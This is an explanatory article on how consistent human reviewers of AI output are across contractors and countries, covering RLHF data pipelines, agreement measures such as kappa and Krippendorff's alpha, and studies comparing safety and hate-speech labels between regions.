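# Consistency of human oversight of AI across regions and reviewer pools

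## Who reviews an AI system's behaviour, and how do their judgments reach the model?

Human oversight of an AI system consists largely of people reading its output and recording judgments on it. Developers use these judgments to train the model, test it, and correct it after release. The industry calls these people annotators, raters, labelers or moderators, depending on the job; *reviewer* here covers all of them. A developer usually hires several *reviewer pools*, each a group that one contractor recruits, trains and manages together, often at a single site. Each pool works from a *guideline*, the written instructions for judging an item. The pools may be on different continents and work in different languages, but their judgments often go into the same model, so if their standards differ, the model learns from an unplanned mix of them.

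### What reviewers do

For training, reviewers usually compare two answers to a user's request and mark which is better, and perhaps by how much. For safety work, they more often label a single answer, for example as safe, unsafe or unsure. For testing, they grade answers, which can be slow. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional work, experts from each occupation compared finished pieces of work without knowing who or what had made them, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Reviewers at social media companies also decide appeals from users who think a post was wrongly removed, and some test programmes send reviewers the cases that automated judges could not decide.

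### One judgment, from guideline to reward model

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker NVIDIA give an unusually full account of how reviewers' judgments reach a model. They produced a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons.

The guideline required reviewers to skip certain requests, such as those that were unsafe or sought medical advice. For the rest, they had to rate each answer on several five-point scales, then mark one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other and justify the choice in a sentence or two. NVIDIA contracted Scale AI to find and manage reviewers for general, scientific and programming requests, and a firm called Translated to do the same for 13 languages other than English. Over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part, and three to five of them judged each item independently.

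As a quality check, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA kept the three judgments closest to one another for each item and discarded the rest. If those three were more than two points apart, they dropped the item. The average of the three became the item's label, and they used the labels to train a *reward model*, which learns from reviewers' judgments to score answers. They report agreement of 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. That figure covers only the judgments left after filtering, so it is a poor measure of how much the reviewers originally agreed.

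The mix of reviewers varied by task. Americans made up 57% of reviewers for general requests but only 25% for programming, where 20% came from India and 15% from Egypt. Egyptian reviewers therefore had real influence over what counted as good code but almost none over what counted as a good general answer.

### How the judgments become behaviour

A reward model is only a scoring device. The method that turns its scores into behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT:

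1. Reviewers write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to each of a further set of requests (33,000 in this case). Reviewers rank them, four to nine at a time, and the developer trains a reward model to predict the rankings.
3. The model answers another 31,000 requests. The reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm shifts the model towards answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started.

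In the third step, the reward model scores the system's outputs in place of the reviewers, so whatever it learned from their rankings, good or bad, influences how the finished system behaves.

Most reward models rest on a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Here a and b are two answers to the same request, and P is the probability that a reviewer prefers a. The reward model gives the answers scores u(a) and u(b), and the formula raises the constant e (2.718...) to the power of each score. P depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for a gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the reviewers' actual choices as probable as possible.

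Ouyang and colleagues write the same relation in slightly different notation. Their reward model takes the request and the answer as inputs, but not the reviewer's identity. If half the reviewers choose a and half choose b, the two answers get equal scores, whether everyone was guessing or two pools firmly disagreed.

OpenAI's team acknowledged that the preferences it trained on were mostly those of its own reviewers and researchers, not some broader set of human values. It had hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork, choosing them partly for how well they agreed with the researchers on sensitive material and on rankings. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Reviewers put helpfulness to the user first during training, but OpenAI had them put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

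Pairs of reviewers who produced the training data agreed 72.6% of the time. In a second group, from the same contractors but without the screening test, pairs agreed 77.3% of the time. This is weak evidence against the idea that screening makes a pool more uniform, though a different mix of items could explain the difference.

Agreement rates for recent systems are similar when the question is equally broad. *GDPval*'s experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, and they agreed 71.4% of the time, more on law and science than on the arts and daily life. Agreement was much higher on narrow questions in *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, where reviewers marked specific criteria as pass or fail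 and agreed 99.8% of the time. The tasks differ too much for these numbers to show a trend, but reviewers have less room to disagree about one specific criterion than about which answer is better overall.

### Where reviewers work, and for whom

The biggest developers outsource much of this labour. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), by the Dutch research centre SOMO, identified at least 30 intermediaries that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon alone used 18, according to *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026).

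Some of these intermediaries are outsourcing firms with offices and employees. Others are platforms, such as Scale AI's Outlier, that treat reviewers as independent contractors and pay them by the task. An outsourcing firm's reviewers can work directly in the client's systems. Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, interviewed a reviewer in Nairobi who worked nights for the outsourcing firm Sama. She used Meta's own software, and Sama's systems only tracked her time. In April 2026 Sama made her and more than 1,000 colleagues redundant after Meta ended the engagement. When a pool closes like this, its members' experience is lost, including any shared reading of the guideline they had worked out, and a replacement pool has to start again.

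Kenya is one of several hubs. Its government promotes the country as the "Silicon Savannah" and counts on outsourcing firms for jobs, according to Fairwork (2025), an Oxford research project. GIZ (2026), Germany's development agency, found many people across South Asia, Southeast Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa working on short-term or micro-contracts without written terms. Reviewers in rich countries report some of the same problems. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a study by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Their median wage was $15 an hour, and 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. People who answer a union's survey may not be typical, but that is unlikely to fully explain so high a percentage.

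Comparing reviewer pools is complicated because the same person can work in several, and because judgments recorded as human may come from an AI model. AFP (2025) interviewed a Venezuelan woman in Medellín, Colombia, who works for five platforms at 5 to 25 US cents a task. Dias found Brazilian reviewers who were checking 40 posts an hour for Meta through the platform Appen. They often asked ChatGPT because they had little time and poor guidelines. Outsiders can rarely check for either problem, because the training materials are confidential and reviewers commonly sign non-disclosure agreements. Many reviewers do not know who the client is.

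### One programme, several kinds of pool

A single project can mix all these arrangements. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) is a safety test for models that read both text and images, with 6,448 prompts from six parts of the Asia-Pacific region. A typical prompt pairs the question "Should I gift this?" with a picture of a clock. The question is innocent in most places, but in Chinese the phrase for giving a clock sounds like the one for attending a funeral.

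Three local reviewers judged each response in the human-rated sample. They read the prompt and the model's response, went through a quality checklist, and then decided separately whether the response was safe under local law and conditions and whether it was culturally appropriate. Two contractors, Welo Data and DesiCrew, supplied most of the paid reviewers. Elsewhere the project relied on volunteers and its own researchers. The last column uses the same kind of scale as before, where 1 means perfect agreement.

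| Reviewers' location | Who judged the responses | Agreement within the pool |
|---|---|---|
| India | 12 paid reviewers, four per language | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| Singapore | 15 paid reviewers | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| Korea, English prompts | 9 paid reviewers | above 0.9 |
| Korea, Korean prompts | 9 research partners, all co-authors | about 0.5 |
| Taiwan | volunteers | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| Pakistan | 3 volunteers, one of them a co-author | 0.35 to 0.65 |
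| Bangladesh | 3 volunteers | 0.91 to 1.00 |

These figures measure how far members of one pool agreed with each other. Because each location had its own prompts, the figures cannot be used to rank countries by consistency or to tell whether Singapore's standard matches India's. The Korean rows differ in both language and reviewers, so the effects of the two cannot be separated. Singapore's high agreement came from Malay and Tamil cohorts, with no Chinese cohort, and a broader pool might well have agreed less. Parrish and colleagues add that the locations combined their ratings in different ways.

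The team then used the labels to tune an automated judge, which scored the models across the whole benchmark and sent uncertain cases back to local reviewers. On the models with the fewest violations, the judge still missed roughly two-thirds of the violations that people had found.

### Random error, systematic difference, and values

Reviewers' judgments vary for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. *Random error* has no consistent direction. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer as before only 68% of the time, or 59% when their original preference had been slight. Such errors average out when enough people judge the same item. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI project that preceded InstructGPT, a single reviewer matched the researchers' choice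 72% of the time, while the most common choice of three reviewers matched it 77%.

A *systematic difference* is a steady gap that more data can measure more precisely but not remove. In *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026), for example, two reviewers compared the same 54 pairs of mathematical explanations, and one called 51% of them ties while the other never used that label.

NVIDIA's data may contain a larger example. Scale AI's reviewers tended to choose "better", while Translated's, who judged the multilingual requests, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that the contractors trained people differently, or that the multilingual requests were easier and the answers closer in quality. Scale AI's reviewers also tended to choose "better" for the programming requests, which came from the same source as the multilingual ones. This counts somewhat against the second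 explanation but is not conclusive, because the two contractors judged separate sets of items.

A steady gap between reviewer pools can come from mistakes or from differences of value. A *mistake* is a judgment that the reviewer would withdraw after seeing an overlooked fact or rereading the guideline. A *difference of value* would remain after both. Statistics alone cannot separate the two, because a pool working from an outdated guideline makes its mistakes as steadily as a pool with different convictions applies its own. Discussion can help to separate them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that its researchers agreed with each other on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Much of their disagreement probably came from things they had overlooked, although the figure would look the same if some of them had given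 way to insistent colleagues.

### What the guideline is for

Whether a difference in reviewers' values is a problem depends on what the developer wanted from them. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of guideline in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. A *prescriptive* guideline sets one standard for reviewers to apply regardless of their own views. Under a *descriptive* guideline, reviewers give their own views. A platform enforcing its rules on hate speech needs a prescriptive guideline, while a researcher studying what different groups find hateful needs a descriptive one.

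They tested the contrast on 200 Twitter posts, which 60 reviewers in three groups of 20 marked as hateful or not. The group that answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful agreed 73.9% of the time. The group with a detailed guideline and instructions to apply it agreed 93.7% of the time. A third group got the prescriptive question with only a short definition of hate speech, and its agreement was 72.5%, no better than that of the people giving their own opinions. Telling reviewers that a standard exists apparently does little unless someone spells the standard out. (High agreement does not make the standard a good one, of course. It means that twenty people could follow it.)

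Under a prescriptive guideline, disagreement is a fault, caused either by a reviewer misapplying the text or by the text not covering the case. Under a descriptive guideline, disagreement is part of the finding, though some of it will always be error. Röttger and colleagues complain that most datasets pursue neither aim clearly, and the guidelines used to train chatbots have the same problem. OpenAI's instructions for evaluating InstructGPT defined helpful, truthful and harmless at some length, which is prescriptive. For borderline cases, they told reviewers to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which comes close to asking for an opinion. NVIDIA chooses between the two aims after collecting the ratings, when it filters them. If three out of five reviewers lean one way and two the other, the filter removes the two minority ratings, whether those reviewers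 misread the item or meant what they marked.

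## How is agreement between reviewer pools measured?

The simplest way to compare two reviewers is to count how often they give the same label, which is called raw agreement. This measure is misleading when most items are harmless, because two reviewers who rarely flag anything will agree nearly all the time, regardless of the content.

The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* illustrates this with two people who label pictures without looking at them. If each tosses a coin, they agree half the time. If each rolls a die and answers yes only on a six, they agree 72% of the time, since both usually answer no. With two dice each, and yes only on a double six, they agree about 95% of the time. (The post gives 85%, which is an arithmetical slip.)

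Raw agreement between reviewers can be high even when agreement corrected for chance is low. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), raw agreement was above 97% both on whether a post was a scam and on whether it was adult content. Corrected for chance, average agreement was 0.25 for scams and 0.71 for adult content.

### Kappa and alpha

The best-known correction is kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960:

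kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The denominator is the largest possible improvement over chance agreement, and kappa is the share of that improvement that the two reviewers achieve.

Suppose one reviewer at site A and one at site B judge the same 100 items. Reviewer A flags 30, reviewer B flags 20, and they both flag 15 of the same items. They both pass 65, so observed agreement is (15 + 65) / 100 = 0.80. If they had flagged items at random at the same rates, both would flag an item with probability 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 and both would pass it with probability 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56, so chance agreement is 0.62. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.47.

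Cohen's kappa requires the same two people to judge every item, which rarely happens in a large pool. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, works with any number of reviewers and with items that some of them skipped. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha can also account for how far apart two judgments are, so that on a five-point scale a 1 against a 5 counts as a worse disagreement than a 1 against a 2. Weighted versions of kappa do the same. The 0.89 that Wang and colleagues reported for NVIDIA's comparisons is a weighted kappa whose penalty grows with the square of the distance. It therefore penalizes two reviewers who each call a different answer "slightly better" no more than two who pick the same answer but call it "slightly better" and "much better", although disagreeing about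 the winner is surely more serious for training a reward model.

Alpha and Cohen's kappa are close but not identical when two reviewers label every item, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, treats them as identical in that case. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each reviewer's own flagging rate, while alpha uses one rate for everybody. For sites A and B the results are almost the same (0.474 and 0.469). The difference matters for comparing pools because alpha is lower than kappa when one site is much stricter than the other. If site A flagged 50 items and site B flagged only 10, all of them among site A's 50, kappa would be 0.20 and alpha 0.05.

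### Rare labels and arbitrary thresholds

When violations are rare, expected chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements can sharply lower a chance-corrected score such as alpha. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean, all doctoral students, labeled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They agreed on 88% of labels about fiscal policy, for an alpha of 0.73, and on 90% of labels about commercial issues, for an alpha of 0.37. Commercial issues were one of four topics that applied to fewer than 14% of the texts, and all four had an alpha below 0.45 despite raw agreement above 85%.

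Kappa scores are unstable when reviewers flag few items. If two reviewers each flag 3 items out of 100 and have 2 in common, kappa is 0.66. If one of them withdraws a shared flag, it falls to 0.39.

Some statisticians prefer Kilem Gwet's alternative, AC1, which assumes less chance agreement when one label dominates. It gives sites A and B a score of 0.68 instead of 0.47 for the same judgments. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 was often steadier than kappa for rare labels and small samples. It also cites the objection that AC1 uses a different model of chance and so does not measure the same thing. A developer learns very little by comparing one pool's AC1 with another pool's kappa.

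There is also no natural passing mark for agreement. On Richard Landis and Gary Koch's widely used 1977 scale, scores from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial", and many researchers treat 0.6 as the minimum. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, consider that minimum unreasonable for subjective work, noting that judgments of toxic comments usually score between 0.2 and 0.4. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, wants stricter minimums of 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 where the result decides whether a system is released. Most data on toxic comments would not meet the minimum for scoring safety.

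Many researchers do not report a corrected agreement figure. Caban found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents lacked one. He chose the papers partly to illustrate known failings, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

### Setting cross-pool agreement against within-pool agreement

To test whether two sites have different standards, researchers need to compare disagreement between the sites with disagreement within each site. Two reviewers at the same site would also disagree on some items, because the items are hard, the guideline is vague or a reviewer is tired. A kappa of 0.47 between sites therefore does not by itself show that their standards differ.

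Wong and colleagues, who work at Google, built their measure, cross-replication reliability, on this comparison. They begin with a cross-pool kappa, in which every pair of judgments contains one from each pool:

cross-pool kappa = 1 − (disagreement between pairs on the same item / disagreement between pairs on any items)

The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog gives an example with four items and two reviewers per pool. Pairing one judgment from each pool gives 16 pairs in which both judgments are on the same item, of which 25% disagree, and 64 pairs in all, of which 43.75% disagree. The cross-pool kappa is 1 − 0.25 / 0.4375, or about 0.43. When each pool supplies only one judgment per item, the formula reduces to Cohen's kappa, so the 0.47 for sites A and B is already a cross-pool kappa.

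The next step is to correct for disagreement inside each pool:

corrected agreement = cross-pool kappa / √(within-pool kappa of A × within-pool kappa of B)

Suppose more reviewers at each site judge the same items, and the within-pool kappas are 0.60 at site A and 0.50 at site B. Dividing the cross-pool kappa of 0.47 by √(0.60 × 0.50) gives a corrected figure of about 0.86. With this much internal disagreement, the two sites could expect a cross-pool kappa of only about 0.55 even if they shared exactly the same standard. Most of the gap between 0.47 and a perfect score therefore comes from noise within each pool, and only a small part from a difference between the pools.

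The formula adapts one that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904 to estimate how strongly two things are correlated when the measurements of both contain errors. The corrected figure is roughly the correlation that the two pools' average judgments would have if each item had an unlimited number of reviewers. Adding reviewers makes each pool's average more reliable. By a related formula, if a pool's single judgments have a reliability of 0.50, the average of three reviewers' judgments has a reliability of 0.75, and the average of ten has a reliability of 0.91. But the correlation between the averages at Sites A and B would still level off at about 0.86, however many reviewers they added.

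The correction makes the questionable assumption that all disagreement inside a pool is noise, including lasting differences between colleagues. If each pool contained the same two opposed camps in the same proportions, corrected agreement between pools would be perfect, even though every reviewer would consistently disagree with some colleagues in the same pool.

### Three cities, 31 labels

Wong and colleagues tried the measure on videos of facial expressions. Reviewers in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur used the same platform and the same form, and marked which of 30 expressions they saw, or "unsure". The dataset holds 3,939,418 judgments of 38,499 videos. Each form has 31 boxes, and each box counts as a judgment, so reviewers completed about 127,000 forms. No city's reviewers judged every video, and no video had more than two reviewers from the same city.

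In the table, the first three columns of figures give kappa within each city. The others give kappa between two cities, with the corrected figure in brackets.

| Expression | Mexico City | Kuala Lumpur | Budapest | Mexico City and Budapest | Kuala Lumpur and Budapest | Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.52 (0.91) | 0.48 (0.80) | 0.60 (0.96) |
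| Sadness | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.47 (0.91) | 0.50 (0.85) | 0.49 (0.85) |
| Contentment | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.27 (0.85) | −0.01 (−0.04) | −0.03 (−0.06) |
| Awe | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.08 (0.69) | 0.06 (0.28) | 0.04 (0.21) |
| Shame | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.11 (2.15) | 0.08 (0.34) | 0.21 (2.31) |

When judging sadness in faces, a reviewer in Mexico City agreed with one in Budapest nearly as often as with a colleague in the same city. For contentment, reviewers in Mexico City agreed with one another fairly well, and those in Kuala Lumpur did better still, but agreement between the two cities was no better than chance. Checking only the agreement within each pool would have missed this difference. It could equally come from reading the faces differently or from understanding the word "contentment" differently.

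The results for awe show why the correction is useful. Agreement between Mexico City and Budapest was 0.08, but agreement within each city was only 0.12. The reviewers were bad at recognising awe in general, and the difference between cities contributed less to the low agreement.

The corrected figure for shame, 2.15, is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. Within-pool agreement in Mexico City was close to zero, and dividing by such a small number inflated the result. Seven of the 93 corrected figures in the full results are above 1. Others are plausible but equally unreliable, such as 0.90 for contemplation between Mexico City and Budapest, where the within-pool kappas were 0.05 and 0.12. The corrected figure is useful only when agreement within both pools is reasonably high. Apart from recalculating the figure on random resamples of the data, Wong and colleagues left methods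 for estimating its margin of error to later work.

Kuala Lumpur had the highest within-pool agreement on all 31 labels, but its corrected agreement with Budapest was above 0.8 on only 6 of them, compared with 19 for Mexico City and Budapest. Its reviewers may have been more careful, but Wong and colleagues warn that when a crowd agrees internally much more than trusted reviewers do, the cause can be collusion or an oversimplified guideline. The Kuala Lumpur figures do not show which explanation is right. Average pay also varied, from $12 an hour in Mexico City to $20 in Budapest, so location was not the only difference between the pools.

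A related measure, from *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023), divides agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else. A ratio of 1 means that group membership makes no difference. When reviewers rated the offensiveness of social media posts, agreement was 0.142 among those from Sub-Saharan Africa and 0.104 between them and everyone else, a ratio of 1.36. The group agreed more internally than with outsiders, but both scores are low, so agreement was weak even within the group.

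To check whether such a ratio is due to chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffle the group labels among the reviewers many times and recalculate the ratio each time. If random groups rarely produce a ratio so far from 1, the members of the real group probably have something in common. A developer could run the same test on reviewers grouped by contractor or site.

### Splitting a rating into its parts

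Agreement scores reduce a great deal of information to one number. A multilevel model instead estimates what each reviewer, item and group contributes to a rating:

rating = average + reviewer effect + item effect + group effect + residual

Suppose reviewers score how harmful an answer is from 1 to 5, and the average score is 2.5. A strict reviewer might add 0.4 to every score, a very harmful answer might add 1.2, and being in one pool might add 0.2. The residual is whatever remains, such as the effect of a lapse of attention or one reviewer's reaction to a particular answer. For yes-or-no labels, the model uses a similar sum to predict the probability that a reviewer flags the answer.

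Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, use such models to find how much of the variation between reviewers a group explains:

1. They fit the model without the group effect and note the variance of the reviewer effects, which measures how widely reviewers differ in strictness.
2. They add the group effect and fit the model again. Differences between groups now have their own term, so the reviewer variance usually falls.
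3. They calculate the fall as a percentage. If the variance drops from 0.50 to 0.45, the group explains 10% of the variation between reviewers.

They also test whether the larger model fits the data significantly better, since an extra term can lower the variance a little by luck.

A multilevel model can combine uneven data from all the subgroups under comparison, whereas agreement scores need plenty of judgments from each one. The model can also include age, sex and other characteristics, which matters if one country's pool is mostly young men. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) used this method on 1,340 chatbot conversations, each with 60 to 104 reviewers from the United States and India, and found that such characteristics mattered in combination.

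Across the eight safety datasets that Saakyan and colleagues analysed, cultural region explained about 5% of the variation between reviewers on average. This is a share of the differences between reviewers, not of all the variation in the ratings, much of which comes from the items. Even 5% could change many labels on borderline items, because if two groups of equal size account for that much of the variation between reviewers, their averages differ by about 0.45 standard deviations, nearly half the typical distance of a reviewer from the mean.

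The model cannot distinguish a strict group from a group with worse items if each group judges its own items, as NVIDIA's two contractors did. In one of the eight datasets, reviewers from each culture judged a separate set of images. This dataset produced the largest figure, 18%, and without it the average falls to about 3%.

The basic group effect is also a single constant, so a pool that is stricter than average about insults to religion and more lenient about violence could have a group effect of zero. To find such a pattern, an analyst needs terms that let the group effect vary by topic and enough judgments on each topic to estimate them.

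### Shared errors and different thresholds

Reviewers can agree with one another and still be wrong. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog describes a trial in which two groups of generalists and a group of experts checked whether advertisements broke Google's policies. The generalists using the old labelling tools agreed with one another more than the experts did, but they also flagged more advertisements. The generalists using new tools agreed with one another less, but their labels were closer to the experts' judgments, especially when the analysts averaged several people's labels.

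Comparing a pool with experts is a good check where real expertise exists, as it presumably does for the company's own advertising policy. It is less persuasive for questions of taste or morality, where the experts are just another pool of reviewers. Agreement also can't correct flaws in the material being reviewed. Caban gives the example of a test in which an AI model plays the users. If the model imitates speakers of some dialects badly, reviewers can agree perfectly about the resulting conversations and still learn nothing reliable about how the system treats real speakers.

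Two pools can also rank items identically but disagree about how severe an item must be before they flag it. James points out that two reviewers' scores can be perfectly correlated even if one reviewer always scores higher. In the earlier example, where site A flags 50 of 100 items and site B flags 10 of those 50, both sites may have ranked all 100 items in the same order of severity, with site B using a much higher threshold for flagging. Kappa is 0.20, which looks like near-total disagreement, but their severity scores could be perfectly correlated. A difference in thresholds may do little harm when reviewers compare two answers, since a reviewer who is strict with both can still pick the same winner. For labels such as safe and unsafe, the threshold is most of what the model is supposed to learn.

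The remedy takes little work, because the flagging rates are already in the data. In the original example, sites A and B disagreed on 20 items, of which site A had flagged 15 and site B only 5. Neither the kappa of 0.47 nor the corrected 0.86 shows this imbalance, which is the clearest sign that site A is stricter.

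## How far do reviewers in different countries differ on the same items?

Few safety datasets record where their reviewers come from, which makes it hard to compare countries. Saakyan and colleagues followed the citations of well-known safety datasets and searched the main conferences on language, vision, machine learning and fairness. Of 1,062 candidate records, only eight reported both the reviewers' demographics, such as age and gender, and a geographic detail, such as country of birth. Their analysis of those eight gives the best overall estimate of how much country matters. Three of the eight, on hate speech, offensive comments and the severity of harms, also show which items reviewers in different countries disagree about.

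### Grouping countries by their values

Most of these datasets have too few reviewers from each country to compare countries individually, so Saakyan and colleagues grouped countries using a map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey. One axis of the map runs from traditional values (religion, deference to authority, national pride) to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of minorities and a say in public decisions. The two axes account for over 70% of the variation between countries in the survey's answers.

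A *cultural zone* is a cluster of countries on this map, such as the Confucian, African-Islamic or English-speaking zone. Zones reflect values and history more than location, which is why the Philippines falls in the Latin America zone. A *quadrant* is one of four broader groups formed by splitting both axes at zero, for example secular and self-expression, or traditional and survival.

As mentioned earlier, zone explained 5% of the variation between reviewers on average, but this share varied considerably across the eight datasets. The table's last two columns give the percentage of items that only one quadrant would judge unsafe, first under the standard threshold and then under a stricter one.

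| What reviewers judged | Reviewers | Variation between reviewers explained by zone | Items only one quadrant would flag | Same, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated images | 636 | 2.6% | 13.9% | 5.6% |
| AI-generated images, a separate set for each culture | 379 | 18.4% | – | – |
| Their own chatbot conversations | 1,303 | 1.4% | – | – |
| Chatbot conversations, US and India | 119 | 7.6% | 13.1% | 7.5% |
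| Hate speech, nearly all reviewers from one zone | 505 | 1.7% (not significant) | 11.1% (1 of 9 items) | 0% |
| Offensive comments, 21 countries | 4,309 | 5.2% | 10.9% | 3.4% |
| Hate speech, five English-speaking countries | 1,039 | 0.4% (not significant) | 11.1% | 2.6% |
| Severity of harms, eight countries | 1,416 | 3.3% | 3.0% (2 of 66 items) | 1.5% |

Demographics explained about as much as zone, 5.3% on average. Because the two overlap, Saakyan and colleagues also tested whether zone adds anything once the model includes age, gender and (where known) ethnicity. It did in six of the eight datasets. One exception was the hate speech dataset in which 97% of reviewers came from a single zone. The other was the first set of AI-generated images, whose reviewers all lived in Britain or the United States and were assigned to zones by country of birth. Zone mattered there only when the model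 left out demographics, probably because ethnicity and country of birth are closely related.

### Items that only one quadrant would flag

A developer needs to know how many labels would change with a different pool, and a percentage of variance does not tell them. Saakyan and colleagues therefore counted *culturally sensitive* items, which exactly one quadrant would judge unsafe. A pool without that quadrant would label such an item safe. They identified these items in three steps:

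1. For each quadrant, they counted the ratings of the item and how many called it unsafe. On most graded scales, anything above "completely safe" counted. They ignored a quadrant with fewer than three ratings, or one whose raters were all of the same gender or age group (or ethnicity, where the data allowed).
2. They estimated the probability that a majority of people in the quadrant would call the item unsafe. The estimate allows for small numbers, so three unsafe votes out of three give 94% and not certainty.
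3. They multiplied one quadrant's probability by the probabilities that each of the other quadrants would call the item safe. If the product exceeded 0.5 for exactly one quadrant, the item was culturally sensitive.

One example is an angry comment asking how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would need to "wise up". None of the eight reviewers from countries with secular and self-expression values rated it offensive, but all five from countries with traditional and self-expression values did.

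By this definition, about 10% of items were culturally sensitive in most of the datasets. The average falls to about 3% if the product must exceed 0.7, and to 0.4% if it must exceed 0.9.

Chance probably accounts for some of the 10%. Suppose two quadrants supply five votes each, and 40% of people in both find a post unsafe. The rule would still label the post culturally sensitive about 27% of the time, because small panels often split differently even when their quadrants have the same standards. With the 0.7 threshold, this would happen only 6% of the time. The problem is smaller where each quadrant has many votes. The conversations judged in the United States and India had about 50 ratings each, split between two quadrants. This dataset had the highest percentage of sensitive items under the stricter threshold, 7.5%, and real differences probably account for much of that figure.

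Saakyan and colleagues conclude that a pool without geographic diversity could miss about 10% of unsafe items, but their counts support a weaker claim. The 10% is a percentage of all items, and it combines the items that only one of the four quadrants flagged. A pool that lacks one quadrant would miss only that quadrant's items. Among the offensive comments, leaving out the traditional, survival quadrant would lose 289 of 4,453 comments (6.5%), and leaving out the secular, survival quadrant would lose only 12. However, the 10% excludes items that two quadrants would flag and two would pass, and a pool from one region could get those wrong as well.

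### Five countries with a common language

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, avoided translation by having people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States judge the same 1,580 English posts. They took 980 posts from an existing, mostly North American dataset. The other 600 came from Reddit and YouTube, 150 for each country except the United States. The researchers found these by searching for terms that local people had suggested. The 1,061 reviewers read a definition of hate speech with examples, then marked posts as hateful or not. Five people from each country judged each post, and the majority decided that country's label.

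The labels from all five countries matched on 56.2% of the posts. Labels from any two countries matched on 78.8% of posts on average, from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

Two panels of five from the same country would also disagree on some posts. To estimate how much disagreement to expect, Lee and colleagues ignored nationality, randomly drew two groups of five from the 25 judgments on each post, and compared the groups' majorities. They repeated this 100,000 times. The random groups agreed on about 81% of posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Agreement between pairs of countries was only about 2 points lower on average. That gap is larger than chance would produce, but most of the 21% disagreement between countries would have occurred between any two panels of this size.

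The average combines two opposite results. Australian and British labels agreed more than those of random groups, by about three standard deviations. Singaporean and South African labels agreed less, by more than eight standard deviations, or about 7 points. Singapore's labels also tended to be the furthest from everyone else's.

It is hard to tell how much of this difference is cultural. Lee and colleagues recruited the Singaporeans through a platform called Tictag, the Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk and the others through Prolific. Different platforms attract different people, although American and British labels agreed unusually well despite this. Agreement within each pool was also lowest in Singapore (alpha of 0.34) and South Africa (0.35), compared with 0.46 in the United States. That alone would reduce the two countries' agreement with each other.

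Lee and colleagues report that pairs of countries further apart on an index of cultural distance agreed less, with a correlation of −0.66. This fits a cultural explanation, but the ten pairs come from only five countries, so the evidence is weaker than the significance test suggests.

The results for these posts also depend on how countries are grouped. Cultural zone explained only 0.4% of the variation between reviewers, the lowest figure in the table. The zones put Singapore and South Africa together, although that pair agreed least. When Saakyan and colleagues instead used quadrants, which separate the two countries, the explained variation rose to 2.3% and became statistically significant.

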